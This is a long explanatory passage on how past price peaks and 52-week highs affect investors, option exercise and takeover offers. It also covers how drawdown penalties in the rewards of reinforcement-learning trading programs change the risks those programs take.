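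The purchase price had the opposite effect on further purchases, because investors were less likely to buy more of a share the further it had fallen below what they paid. *The Follow-on Purchase and Repurchase Behavior of Individual Investors* (Weber and Welfens, 2007) found that people in a laboratory experiment preferred to buy more of a share that had fallen since their first purchase. Both findings can be true, because Weber and Welfens compared falling shares with rising ones, whereas Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues compared small losses with large ones. An investor may well prefer a share that has fallen a little to one that has risen, and still avoid one that has fallen a lot.

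Missed peaks can also affect a later investment in the same share. Bansal, Jacob and Pandey (2021), in *Influence of endogenous reference points on the selling decisions of retail investors*, studied American investors in the 1990s who sold a share and later bought it again. These investors tended to sell the second time when their return was close to the best they could have earned the first time. The return they had actually earned had a larger effect, which lasted for two later rounds of investment, while the effect of the missed peak lasted for only one. The peak effect appeared only among men.

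### What the habit costs

To estimate the cost, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues imagined an investor who needs to sell one of two shares, each worth £1,000. One is above its peak and the other is below. On average, the shares that investors sold above the peak beat the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies, by 2.0% over the next year, while the shares they kept below the peak trailed the index by 1.3%. Selling the share below its peak would therefore have left the investor £32.65 better off after a year. Over the first month, the difference was only 0.5 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

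Investors who expected a fallen share to rebound were therefore wrong, on average, to keep it rather than the one they sold. The purchase price led to a slightly larger cost of £36.22.

For homes, the equivalent difference was 6.0 percentage points over two years, but this is harder to regard as a cost. Most owners have only one home, so they could not have sold a different one. Many sellers also buy another home straight away and benefit from any later rise in the market.

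### Keeping a risk and raising it

The earlier version of the paper includes a simple prospect-theory model of why an owner might hold on. It assumes that people who have seen several prices measure gains and losses from the highest. Suppose a share that cost 100 rises to 110 and falls back to 100, and will next move to 110 or 90 with equal probability. The owner measures from 110 and holds on, just as the owner of an account that had fallen from 100 to 90 accepted a fair coin toss. If the share had instead fallen to 90 and recovered to 100, the owner would measure from 100 and sell.

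In this model the owner accepts an existing risk, whereas a hedge-fund manager who gambles for resurrection adds risk by borrowing more or buying more volatile assets. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues studied only sales and further purchases of shares that investors already owned, so their results don't show whether people below a peak would switch to more volatile shares. The habit might even lead investors to sell volatile shares sooner, because these rise above their old peaks more often.

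The investors were most likely to sell once the price had passed the peak, which suggests that many of them mainly wanted to get back to it. This also makes them different from a fund manager, who has to pass the high-water mark to earn a performance fee.

Holding a share doesn't always keep risk constant. Suppose an investor has £5,000 in a share and £5,000 in cash, and the share falls by 20%. If she does nothing, the share makes up 44% of her money instead of 50%. She would have to buy another £500 of it to return to 50%. Buying more after a fall can therefore simply restore an investor's earlier level of risk. But if investors had wanted only to restore that proportion, they would have bought more as a share fell further below its purchase price, and they did the opposite.

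The effect on an investor's total risk also depends on what she would have done with the money from a sale. Keeping it in cash would reduce her risk, but buying another share might not. The main analysis covers only days on which an investor sold something, so the peak may have affected only which share was sold. Better evidence that peaks prevent sales, rather than just change which share is sold, comes from all the days on which investors logged in. Sales were about a tenth as common on these days as in the main analysis, but the peak had much the same proportional effect.

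### Why laboratory results differ

People in experiments seem to care much less about the peak. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) showed 63 price charts to 55 students, each chart with three to ten daily prices. The students imagined that they had bought the share at the first price and named the selling price at which they would feel "neither happy nor unhappy", which the researchers treated as the student's reference point.

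They designed the charts in pairs that differed in only one respect. In one pair, the prices were 250, 200, 150 and 200 euros in the first chart and 150, 200, 250 and 200 in the second. The highest, lowest, average and latest prices are the same, but the purchase price is 100 euros higher in the first chart. The average reference point was 235 euros for the first chart and 182 for the second. In another pair, only the highest price differed, by 50 euros, and the average reference points were 4 euros apart. Across all the charts, the purchase price had a weight of about 50%, the latest price 30% and the prices in between 20% combined. *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011), the published version of the study, also reports that the first and latest prices matter most.

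One chart, in which a share went from 200 to 250 and back to 200, closely resembles the situation in the model where the owner measures gains and losses from the highest price. The students' average reference point for this chart was 208, far below the 250 that the model assumes. It was 202 when the price had stayed at 200 throughout.

Regret may explain much of the difference. Baucells and colleagues told the students that they had been on holiday since buying the share and had been unable to trade, so the students had no missed sale to regret. The Barclays customers could have sold at the peak. If a peak matters because people regret not selling at it, it should matter less to those who had no chance to sell. Consistent with this, the peak doesn't affect sales by investors who bought after it.

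The experiment also measured how students expected to feel about a price, which may not be how they would decide whether to sell. Baucells and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy in which students chose in each period whether to sell an imaginary asset. They were more willing to sell when its price matched its historical peak. Baucells and colleagues object that Gneezy didn't formally test the peak against other reference points. But their own charts covered at most ten days, which left little time for a peak to become familiar, and their students were paid €8 whatever they answered.

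Both sets of findings show that the purchase price matters, as it affected sales in the Barclays data too. They may also agree that recent prices matter. In *Investor Logins and the Disposition Effect* (2025), Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues found that the price an investor saw at the last login is another reference point. If a share has fallen since then, its owner is less likely to sell it, even if it is still above the purchase price.

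## The 52-week high in option exercise, takeovers and share returns

The 52-week high is the highest price at which a share has traded over the past year. It is the same for everyone, unlike the peaks that homeowners and private investors remember, which depend on when each of them bought. Newspapers and brokers report it, and Della Vedova, Grant and Westerholm (2023), in *Investor Behavior at the 52-Week High*, call it perhaps the most noticeable trading cue an individual has. Employees, company directors and traders can all compare today's price with it, even if they bought at different prices or never bought at all.

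The 52-week high can fall, unlike a true running maximum. Suppose a share reached 100 fourteen months ago and has not traded above 80 since. The peak of 100 is now more than a year old, so a price of 81 would be a new 52-week high, although it is 19% below that peak.

### Employees who cash in their options

Many companies give employees call options on company shares. Employees usually can't sell these options, so the only way to turn one into cash is to exercise it and sell the shares.

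Exercising an option early has a cost. Suppose an option with four years left allows an employee to buy a share at 80, and the share trades at 100. Exercising it now brings in 20. By the Black–Scholes formula, with a volatility of 30% a year and interest rates of zero, the option is worth about 33, so the employee gives up about 13. It may be reasonable to accept that loss to reduce risk, because the employee's salary depends on the same company. But the highest share price of the past year is not part of the calculation.

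The 52-week high also matters to employees who hold stock options. In *Psychological Factors and Stock Option Exercise*, Heath, Huddart and Lang (1999) studied more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. After allowing for economic reasons to exercise, they found that employees exercised roughly twice as many options when the share price was above its maximum for the previous year. *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees* confirmed the pattern in a larger sample of 756 firms between 1994 and 1997. Employees exercised more options when the share hit a 52-week high and fewer when it hit a 52-week low, even after adjustments for the share's recent returns.

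An employee who exercises an option and sells the shares swaps a volatile asset for cash. A rise in the share price past its 52-week high therefore leads employees to take less risk, and those who wait for that high bear the risk longer than they otherwise would.

### Takeover offers

A company that wants to buy another usually has to offer more than the market price. How much more is partly guesswork, because it depends on future savings and on which side bargains better. Baker, Pan and Wurgler (2012) argue in *The effect of reference point prices on mergers and acquisitions* that this uncertainty allows past peaks in the target's share price to influence the offer.

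The study covered 7,020 offers for listed US companies between 1984 and 2007, and compared each offer with the target's share price 30 days before the announcement. The median offer was about a third above that price, and the median 52-week high was just over a fifth above it. The 52-week high excluded prices from the 30 days before the announcement, to avoid counting a high caused by rumours of the bid.

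The most common takeover offer price was exactly the target's 52-week high. Offers also clustered at the highs of the past 13, 26, 39 and 104 weeks. Most bidders offered some other price, with many just above the 52-week high and relatively few just below it.

Microsoft's 2008 bid of $31 a share for Yahoo was 62% above the latest closing price, but press reports noted that it was below Yahoo's 52-week high of $34.08, and one explained that boards typically demand at least that much. Directors also cite the high when they want shareholders to accept a bid. In 2007, Cablevision's management recommended a bid from the company's controlling family and showed shareholders a slide comparing it with several recent highs.

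The 52-week high affects the offer most when it is close to the current price. As long as the high is no more than 25% above the price, each extra 10% on the high adds about 3.3% to the offer. Between 25% and 75%, the same increase adds only 1%, and beyond that about 0.7%. Prospect theory predicts this flattening, because each further dollar of loss matters less. But a high far above the current price may also be an implausible guide to value. Baker and his co-authors remark that Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, could hardly have used its 52-week high in negotiations with JP Morgan.

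The link between highs and offers could have a more ordinary explanation. If a target was worth 100 under last year's strategy and is worth 70 under this year's, a bidder could hope to get back to 100 by undoing the managers' mistakes. To test this, Baker and colleagues replaced the target's own high with the 52-week high of the whole stock market. The market's high predicted offers about as strongly, even though no bidder can reverse a market-wide fall by replacing one company's managers. They also compared the target's high with the price that its shares had exceeded on only a tenth of days. The two prices are usually close, and both reflect the company's recent value, but the high still had an effect of its own.

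Offers above the high were also more likely to succeed, with 78.3% completed compared with 69.9% of those below it. This is partly because offers above the high tend to be more generous. After allowing for the size of the offer, Baker and his co-authors still found that the success rate jumped by 4.4 to 6.4 percentage points at the high. A bidder whose offer is just below the high can therefore noticeably improve its chances by adding a few cents.

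Target shareholders who sell above the peak usually reduce their risk if the bidder pays in cash, because they no longer depend on how the company performs. Bidders paid in cash in 44% of the offers with a known form of payment. If the bidder pays in its own shares, the target's shareholders exchange one risky holding for another.

Baker and his co-authors concluded that investors saw the part of a takeover offer explained by the target's 52-week high as overpayment. Over the three days around an announcement, the bidder's shares lost 1.5% on average relative to the market. Each extra 10% on the offer was associated with a further loss of only 0.4%, presumably because some targets are worth a high price. But an extra 10% explained by the 52-week high was associated with a further loss of 2.45%.

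That conclusion holds only if the target's distance from its high affects the bidder's shares solely through the offer price. But investors may also dislike the purchase of a company that has recently fallen a long way, whatever the price. Another reason for caution is that bidders' estimated losses add up to about five times the extra amount they paid because of the high. Baker and his co-authors suggest that the market overreacted, or that shareholders came to expect the same managers to overpay again.

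By the simpler measure, the 52-week high accounted for about $24 million of the price in an average completed deal, or 9.6% of the premium. A bidder influenced by the high pays more for the same business, so it has more to lose if the takeover disappoints, even though it isn't looking for more risk.

A 52-week high far above current prices may also discourage companies from bidding. Using quarterly data from 1973 to 2007, Baker and his co-authors found that when the market was 10 percentage points below its 52-week high, the number of mergers was 18% lower relative to its trend. They call this evidence preliminary. Companies have other reasons to avoid takeovers after the market falls, such as the lower value of the shares they could use as payment.

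### Why shares near the high might do better

If people are too willing to sell at the high, the shares they sell should go on to do well. In *The 52-Week High and Momentum Investing*, George and Hwang (2004) ranked American shares each month by the ratio of the current price to the 52-week high, then compared the top 30% with the bottom 30% over the next six months. Between 1963 and 2001, the shares near their highs did do better, earning about 0.45 percentage points a month more than those far below theirs.

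Economists already knew that shares with high recent returns tend to keep outperforming, a pattern they call momentum. A share's past return is related to its nearness to its 52-week high, but the two measures can differ. A share that has doubled from 50 to 100 and one that has risen from 95 to 100 can both be at their highs, despite very different past returns. George and Hwang found that nearness to the high predicted later returns better than past returns did.

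They attributed the pattern to anchoring, the tendency to start from a conspicuous number and adjust too little. Suppose a share trades at 95, its 52-week high is 100, and good news makes it worth 110. Traders who think of 100 as expensive hesitate to bid more, so the price rises only to 101. Over the following months, company results confirm the news and the price reaches 110. Anyone who bought at 101 earns the 9% that the price should have gained immediately.

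Anchoring has the opposite effect on a share far below its high. If a share has fallen from 100 to 50 and bad news makes it worth 40, traders who compare it with 100 think it is already cheap and are slow to sell. The price drops to 47 and then drifts down to 40. In both cases the price ends up where the news implied, so the later movement should not reverse. George and Hwang found no long-run reversal, which counts against the idea that excited buyers had overpriced shares near their highs.

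Professional forecasters show a similar hesitation. Della Vedova and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Justin Birru, who found that analysts lowered their price targets as shares approached the 52-week high and that the companies' earnings then surprised them more often.

### Who sells at the high

Della Vedova and his co-authors looked for the sellers directly in the official records of trades on the Helsinki stock exchange from 2000 to 2009. The records identify each buyer and seller as a household or an institution, and the researchers kept only the trades between the two groups. They could also tell whether a household had used a limit order, an instruction to trade only at a chosen price or better, or had accepted the price available at the time.

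| Share price at the start of the day | Household sales per 100 trades with institutions |
|---|---|
| Average day | 50 |
| Within 3% of the 52-week high | 56 |
| At the 52-week high | 65 |

Households also used limit orders for more of their sales when the share was at its high (65%) than on other days (47%). The researchers repeated the test at prices one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way up the year's range and found no similar effect. This suggests that households were responding to the high and not just to a rising price.

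Barclays customers did not respond this way to highs set before they bought a share. But the two results are compatible if most of the Finnish households that sold had owned the share when it set its earlier high.

These orders could explain the slow rise in George and Hwang's account. If many households have offered to sell at 100, a buyer with good news can buy many shares at that price before it rises. Some of those households may have placed their orders weeks earlier and not heard the news. They only need to have decided in advance to sell at 100, whether or not they believe it is the right price.

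Shares did better after a 52-week high when households had sold more of them through limit orders. Della Vedova and his co-authors divided shares at their highs into three groups by the amount of this selling. The group with the most selling returned 1.1% more over the next 90 days than shares at their highs in general, and 1.7% more over 180 days. Those gains went to the institutions that had bought the shares.

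Heavy household selling may delay a share's rise, but it may also partly reflect strong demand from well-informed buyers. A limit order to sell goes through only if someone wants to buy at that price, and institutions with good information are most eager to buy just before a share rises.

### Attention and risk as rival explanations

A new high attracts attention, which could by itself increase trading and move prices. In Finland, however, households were net sellers at the high, which suggests that attention did not work mainly by bringing in new private buyers. It may instead make the high a stronger anchor. When a share reached its high for the first time in at least a week, sales made up about 72% of households' net daily trades.

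Option prices fit both the anchoring and the attention explanations. *How the 52-week high and low affect option-implied volatilities and stock return* reports that option traders expect smaller price swings as a share approaches its high, and that volatility increases once the price breaks through. Anchoring would produce this sequence if traders' hesitation delayed the price's response to news and the price then caught up quickly. But a breakthrough also attracts attention, which could raise volatility by itself.

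The same study finds that a share's beta, the most familiar measure of its risk, falls as its price approaches the high. Beta describes how strongly a share moves with the market. Judged by beta, shares near their highs should earn less, so greater risk of this kind does not explain their higher returns.

George, Hwang and Li found in 2018 that a different model, the investment CAPM, can account for the returns of a strategy based on the 52-week high. In this model, a company keeps investing until the expected profit on a new project just covers the return its investors require. If a company expects high profits and still invests little, its investors must require a high return. Shares near their highs could then earn more because they belong to such companies, without any anchoring. This would not explain why employees, households and takeover bidders pay attention to the high.

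In 2023, Della Vedova and his co-authors described the return pattern as robust. But their data end only five years after George and Hwang's article, so they can't show whether the pattern has weakened since professional investors learned of it.

### The market as a whole

Evidence that peaks can predict returns for the whole market has held up less well. In *Investor attention, psychological anchors, and stock return predictability*, Li and Yu (2012) found that market returns were higher after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was near its 52-week high. Nearness to the Dow's all-time high predicted lower returns.

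Li and Yu treated the Dow's nearness to its 52-week high as a sign that traders had reacted too little to news, and its nearness to its all-time high as a sign that they had reacted too much. When the Dow is at its all-time high, it is also at its 52-week high, so the two effects oppose each other. Expected returns are highest when the market has partly recovered from a crash and is at its highest for a year but well below its record.

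Chu, He and colleagues (2016), in *Market Sentiment and Paradigm Shifts in Equity Premium Forecasting*, point to a weakness that Li and Yu had reported in their own results. The 52-week high predicted returns when Li and Yu calculated it from the Dow, but not when they used a much broader index of shares on the New York and American stock exchanges. Chu and colleagues found it puzzling that a general bias should depend on the choice of index, though investors may simply pay more attention to the Dow.

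Chu and his co-authors then divided the data by investor sentiment. The 52-week highs of both indices predicted returns only when investors were optimistic, which was about 20% of the time. They argue that well-informed traders normally correct mispricing quickly, but that limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) prevent this when optimism has pushed prices too high. The argument is plausible, but researchers who divide a sample after a predictor has failed in part of it are more likely to find a period in which it works by luck.

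Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, tested both measures on longer data, up to 2020, and found little support for either. Both effects had the direction Li and Yu reported, but neither was close to statistically significant (t-values of 0.40 for the 52-week high and −0.32 for the all-time high). The effect of the 52-week high was positive in the first half of the sample and negative in the second. Forecasts based on either measure were slightly worse than assuming that returns would equal their past average.

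Many other predictors of market returns have performed just as badly. The published version of the study, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024), re-examined 29 predictors from recent articles and found that more than a third were no longer significant, even in samples that included the original data. The test may slightly understate the predictive power of Li and Yu's measures because it considers each one separately. If two measures usually rise together but have opposite effects, each can hide the other's effect.

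## Trading programs trained with a drawdown penalty

The 52-week high influences investors even though no rule requires them to use it. In a trading program, the programmer decides whether the peak matters, for example by adding a drawdown penalty to the reward the program learns from. Programmers usually add the penalty to make the program more careful. Some penalties do this after a loss, but others reward the program for taking more risk below the peak than at it.

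### How a program learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually on past prices. At each step, often one trading day, it receives the state, a list of numbers describing the market and its account, and chooses what to buy or sell. A simulation then calculates the account's new value and returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the program to make choices followed by more reward more likely, and repeats this over many thousands of steps. The aim is to maximize the sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If each day's delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, a common choice, a reward 100 days away counts for about 37% as much as one today.

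Almahdi and Yang did early work on drawdowns in this kind of training in *An Adaptive Portfolio Trading System* (2017). According to *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2025), Almahdi and Yang combined transaction costs with the expected maximum drawdown. This is the largest drawdown on each path that prices might take, averaged over many paths. More recent designs mostly use the drawdown on the path the program is following, which the simulation can calculate at every step.

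### Three recent designs

Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, trained a program to trade 30 large American shares, using prices and a language model's ratings of the news. They penalise the square of the drawdown at every step. If d is the drawdown as a fraction of the peak, the reward is

0.0001 × (change in value ÷ starting value) − 0.1 × d².

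The daily penalty for a 20% drawdown is four times as large as for a 10% drawdown, and it continues until the program is back at its peak.

Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, penalise only new falls. Their program divides its money between cash and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and its reward is

r − λ × max(d − d_previous, 0) − two smaller penalties,

where r is the day's return. If the drawdown grows from 10% to 12%, the program pays for the extra 2%. If it stays at 12%, the program pays nothing more. The weight λ is 0.05 in normal markets and rises with the VIX, an index of the price swings that option traders expect, to a maximum of 0.125. This is a mild penalty. At the peak, a loss of 1% counts as if it were 1.05%, or at most 1.125%, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's formula a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain.

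Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a hard drawdown limit as well as a penalty. Their software checks each order before placing it. If δ is the limit, the order has to satisfy

δ − d_next ≥ 0.9 × (δ − d),

where d_next is a cautious forecast of the next day's drawdown. The forecast assumes that every share will return its recent average minus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely its returns vary. If an order fails the test, the software replaces it with the closest one that passes.

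In effect, the program may put at most a tenth of its cushion at risk each day. Suppose the limit is 20%, the peak is 100, and every share has a daily standard deviation of 1.5% and an average return of zero. At 100 the cushion is 20, so the forecast loss can be up to 2 and the program can invest everything. At 90 the forecast loss can be at most 1, so the program can invest about 74% of the account. At 85 it can invest about 39%, and at 80 it can invest nothing. The Grossman–Zhou rule reduces risk in the same way.

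However, the limit is only as reliable as the forecast. If returns follow a bell curve, a share does worse than its forecast on about one day in six. Also, once the account has broken the limit, the formula requires a gain. At 75 the cushion is −5, and the order has to bring it to at least −4.5. Cash can't recover half a point in a day, so the program would have to find shares with a forecast gain, and there may not be any.

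### What each penalty rewards

A single bet shows how the shape of a penalty affects risk-taking. Suppose the peak is 100 and a program's last decision is whether to accept a fair coin toss that moves the account up or down by 10. The average profit is zero, so only the penalty matters. The table shows how much the bet adds to the expected penalty, where c is the penalty weight and drawdowns are in percentage points.

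| What the program pays for | Cost of the bet at 100 | Cost of the bet at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawdown | 5c | 0 |
| Squared drawdown | 50c | 100c |
| New falls from the peak | 5c | 5c |
| Maximum drawdown, if the account has already been at 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawdown, up to a cap of 10 points | 5c | −5c |

With a linear penalty on drawdown, the program is cautious at the peak and risk-neutral below it. Suppose the peak is 100, the penalty is c per point of drawdown, and the program can take an even bet of 10 points. At 100, a win leaves the penalty at 0 and a loss raises it to 10c. At 90, the penalty is already 10c, and the bet changes it to 0 or 20c, which still averages 10c. Squaring the drawdown makes the program cautious at both levels, and more so at 90, because falling from 90 to 80 adds three times as much penalty as falling from 100 to 90.

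A penalty on new falls is the same for both positions. A maximum-drawdown penalty depends on the account's history. If the account has already been at 80, returning there adds no penalty, but if its lowest value so far is 90, the bet at 90 adds a penalty of 5c.

Capping the penalty encourages gambling. At 90 the penalty is already at its maximum of 10c, so a further loss doesn't increase it, while a return to 100 removes it. The program would therefore accept some bets that lose money on average. If c is 0.5, a coin toss leading to 100 or 76 loses 2 points on average but reduces the expected penalty by 2.5. The program is gambling for resurrection, like a manager who has little left to lose.

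Some real designs cap penalties because very large ones can make training unstable. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a currency-trading program whose penalty on new falls grows once the drawdown is severe. But Saidd also clips the total reward at each step. Once a loss is big enough to reach the clip, a bigger loss on the same day adds no further penalty, so one enormous loss can bring a smaller total penalty than several moderate ones.

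A programmer can also create a cap by accident. Suppose the training reward subtracts c for each point of drawdown every day, and the simulation stops if the account falls to 80. If a program's account stays at 81, 19 points below its peak, for the remaining 50 days, the penalties total 950c. If it loses one more point, the simulation ends and the penalties stop. Unless the programmer adds a large penalty for reaching the limit, training encourages the program to reach it. Ending the simulation then works like a good outside payoff for a hedge-fund manager.

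### Favourable bets

A trading program looks for bets that make money on average, and the results are different for these bets. Suppose the program can stake any amount on a bet that it wins 60% of the time, gaining or losing the stake. Its reward is the profit in points minus the penalty. The next table gives the best stake when the squared penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the others have a weight of 1.

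| What the program pays for | Best stake at 100 | At 90 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawdown | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Squared drawdown | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| New falls from the peak | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum drawdown, if the account has already been at 80 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

With a linear penalty, the program stakes exactly enough for a win to return the account to its peak. It resembles the shareholders who mainly want to get back to the old high, although it has no feelings about the loss. With a squared penalty, the stake also grows after a large loss, because a win removes more of the penalty when the drawdown is deep. The increase isn't steady, because at 95 the best stake is 2, slightly less than at the peak, where there is no penalty to reduce and a win takes the account to a new high.

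Yerra and Allam expected the opposite, writing that deeper drawdowns create "increasingly strong pressure to reduce exposure". That is true for a fair bet, as the first table shows, but not for a sufficiently favourable one.

A maximum-drawdown penalty makes the program more cautious as it approaches its old low point, much as a drawdown limit at that point would. A penalty on new falls makes the program bet the same stake everywhere. That stake is zero when the penalty's weight is 1 and the largest the program can bet when the weight is below 0.5.

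### Many steps instead of one

If the program is penalized for its drawdown every day, its best stake also depends on how many days remain. Suppose it makes the 60% bet once, then holds cash and incurs the squared penalty on each of the next 50 days. The best stake falls from 2.5 to 0.05 at the peak, but only from 3 to 2 at 90 and from 5 to 4 at 80. With more days left, an early recovery avoids more penalties and a loss from the peak incurs more. A program that keeps trading has another reason to be cautious at the peak, because any gain raises the level from which its later drawdowns are measured.

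A penalty on new falls does not push the program to recover quickly, but it applies again each time the account relapses. An account that goes from 100 to 90, back to 100 and down to 90 again incurs a penalty of 20c, while one that falls to 90 and stays there incurs 10c. Over time, this is close to a penalty on all losses. Saidd notes that an added reward term is certain to leave the best strategy unchanged only if it has a special form, which drawdown penalties generally lack. Roughly, if the term deducts reward when the program enters a situation, it must restore the same amount when the program leaves. A penalty on new falls restores nothing when the account recovers.

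Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, set the penalty for each new fall at its square times a constant, c. A drop of 10 points in one day then carries a penalty of 100c, but ten daily drops of 1 point carry a total penalty of only 10c. This discourages sudden losses much more than slow ones.

Cohen, Hebner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*, tested what happens when an investor cuts risk during a drawdown. They simulated an investor who divides money among 100 large American shares and cash for a month, and who is penalized for time spent below a recent high. They compared five strategies. Two, holding only cash and spreading the money equally over the shares, kept drawdowns small but were worth the least to the investor. The third, the ordinary strategy, ignores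 drawdowns. The fourth follows the ordinary strategy but shrinks every position during a drawdown, by about 39% if the account is 0.1 below the high. For the fifth, they trained neural networks to find the best strategy under the penalty.

The table shows the results of the ordinary strategy and the last two, for an average starting wealth of 1. Each value is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount the investor would find as attractive as the uncertain result.

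| Strategy | Value after the penalty | Value without the penalty | Average drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.310 | 1.613 | 0.094 |
| Cuts risk in a drawdown | 1.273 | 1.418 | 0.096 |
| Learned | 1.338 | 1.448 | 0.046 |

Cutting risk in a drawdown did worse than not cutting it, even on the objective that included the penalty. It also failed to reduce the average drawdown, probably because smaller positions recovered more slowly, so the investor spent longer below the high. The learned strategy halved the average drawdown. The calculations above suggest it would do this by taking less risk near the high, but Cohen and colleagues report only its overall results.

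The investor's prospects in this simulation are unrealistically good. The ordinary strategy turns 1 into the equivalent of 1.61 in a month, because the investor knows the average return of every share and can borrow without limit. With weaker prospects, the investor would be less likely to recover quickly and would give up less by cutting risk. The result also applies to only one way of cutting risk, and a gentler one might have done better.

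### Why the program must see the peak

A trading program can respond to its peak only if its state includes the peak or the drawdown. Suppose two accounts both stand at 90, but one is at its peak and the other has fallen from 100. With the linear penalty and the 60% bet, the best stake is 0 for the first account and 10 for the second. If the state includes only the current balance, the program has to choose the same stake for both. When the two cases are equally common in training, it does best by staking 10 each time, which is too much whenever the account is at its peak. Leaving out the peak and the drawdown also makes learning harder, because the same stake at the same balance can bring different penalties.

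Cohen and colleagues therefore add the recent high to the state. They use a smoothed version, which rises towards the investor's wealth when wealth is above it and never falls. If wealth stays level, the smoothed high closes only a little over half of the gap in a month, so an investor who has just made a large gain can lose some of it before the penalty starts. With a maximum-drawdown penalty, the state would also have to include the worst drawdown so far.

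Duong and Huynh include the current drawdown among their program's 13 inputs, although their program needs it less than most because its penalty on new falls hardly depends on the distance from the peak. Yerra and Allam's squared penalty depends heavily on that distance, but the 421 inputs they list include neither the peak nor the drawdown. The inputs listed by Karzanov and colleagues and by Abbade and Costa also omit both. These programs may detect a market fall from recent prices, but they can't determine how far their own account is below its peak.

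The program that Orra and colleagues trained doesn't take its peak as an input either, although the software that checks its orders does. The program can therefore propose the same trades whether its account is at 100 or 85, and the software has to scale them down.

### Tests on market data

Orra and colleagues ran the clearest test of a drawdown limit, because they removed it while keeping the other main parts of their system. On the 30 Dow Jones shares, from January 2024 to September 2025, the maximum drawdown was 18.0% with the limit and 25.9% without it. The total return was almost the same, at 54.0% with the limit and 53.0% without it. They also compared limits from 5% to 20% and found the best balance of return and risk in the middle of that range.

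The limit did not keep drawdowns small everywhere. In Taiwan the program's maximum drawdown was 28.4%, larger than any of the limits compared on the Dow, though buying and holding the shares led to a drawdown of 33.8%. On the Dow, the program's drawdown was 18.0%, larger than the 15.9% from buying and holding.

Karzanov and colleagues tested a reward that Wu and colleagues had proposed. If r is the return, m the maximum drawdown, a the drawdown that the programmer is willing to accept and k a constant, the reward is

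k × (e^a − e^m) / (1 + e^(−r)).

In this formula, the return has little effect on the reward. With a target of 20% and no drawdown yet, one more point of drawdown lowers the reward about nine times as much as a 1% return raises it. The formula is also flawed once the drawdown exceeds the target, because the reward is then negative and a higher return makes it more negative. Suppose the peak was 100, the account fell to 75 and it now stands at 85. If m is the largest drawdown so far, it stays at 25%, and a 5% gain brings a lower reward than a 5% loss.

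In the test, the programs divided money between global shares, government bonds and a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The table compares the 60/40 portfolio with the average of 20 programs trained on this reward.

| Test period | Standard portfolio: yearly return | Maximum drawdown | Drawdown reward: yearly return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 5.6% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
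| Pandemic | 10.5% | 21.6% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| After the pandemic | −2.6% | 22.5% | −3.8% | 22.4% |

In the first two periods, the programs earned somewhat less than the standard portfolio but had much smaller drawdowns. In the last period, they earned less and had almost the same drawdown, probably because shares and bonds fell together and the programs couldn't hold cash, which left them no safe choice.

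Duong and Huynh's results show how much chance can affect this kind of training. They compared their program with a simpler one that had a linear drawdown penalty, using data from 2020 to 2022. In the main run, the simpler program's maximum drawdown was 9.5%, compared with 34.1% for buying and holding SPY. But when they trained it with five different random seeds, its maximum drawdown averaged 35.5%. On two other index funds it matched buy-and-hold exactly, so the penalty made no visible difference there.

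The figures for the simpler program are also hard to reconcile. The main run used one of the five seeds. If one of the five drawdowns was 9.5% and the average was 35.5%, the standard deviation would have to be at least 13 points, but Duong and Huynh report 3.2.

Their own program did better, with an average maximum drawdown of 18.8% and an average total return of 27.3% over the five seeds. The penalty on new falls probably contributed little. A fixed rule determines 60% of the program's position, and the learned part determines 40%. When prices are trending down and the VIX is extremely high, the rule sets a target of −80%, a bet that the market will fall. Even if the learned part's target is 100% invested, the combined position is 0.4 × 100% − 0.6 × 80%, or −8%. The program therefore leaves the market in these conditions regardless of what it has learned from the penalty.

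Yerra and Allam's program had a maximum drawdown of 42.5% between 2019 and 2023, compared with 36.7% for buying and holding the same shares. It lost 9.8% in March and April 2020, when buy-and-hold gained 2.5%, and 38.9% in 2022, when buy-and-hold lost 29.0%. It did better than buy-and-hold only in the recovery between those two periods. A separate rule that stopped it from buying in turbulent markets may have made it miss the rebound in spring 2020.

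These losses are surprising given the reward. With the published weights, the daily penalty for a 10% drawdown is a thousand times the reward for a 1% gain. A program that had fully learned to maximize this reward would have held almost only cash. Either the training fell far short of the best strategy, or the software scaled the two terms differently from the formula. Yerra and Allam also didn't compare their program with one trained without the penalty, so we can't conclude from its poor results that the penalty increased risk.

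The other two studies offer less direct evidence. Saidd found that adding more penalties did not consistently improve results, but tested the program only on its training data. In the same study, programs that could add to existing positions had smaller drawdowns, but some of them could add to losing positions, which can look safe in training until the market fails to recover. Abbade and Costa chose their penalty's weight by searching for the best ratio of return to volatility, and they warn that such a search can increase drawdowns.

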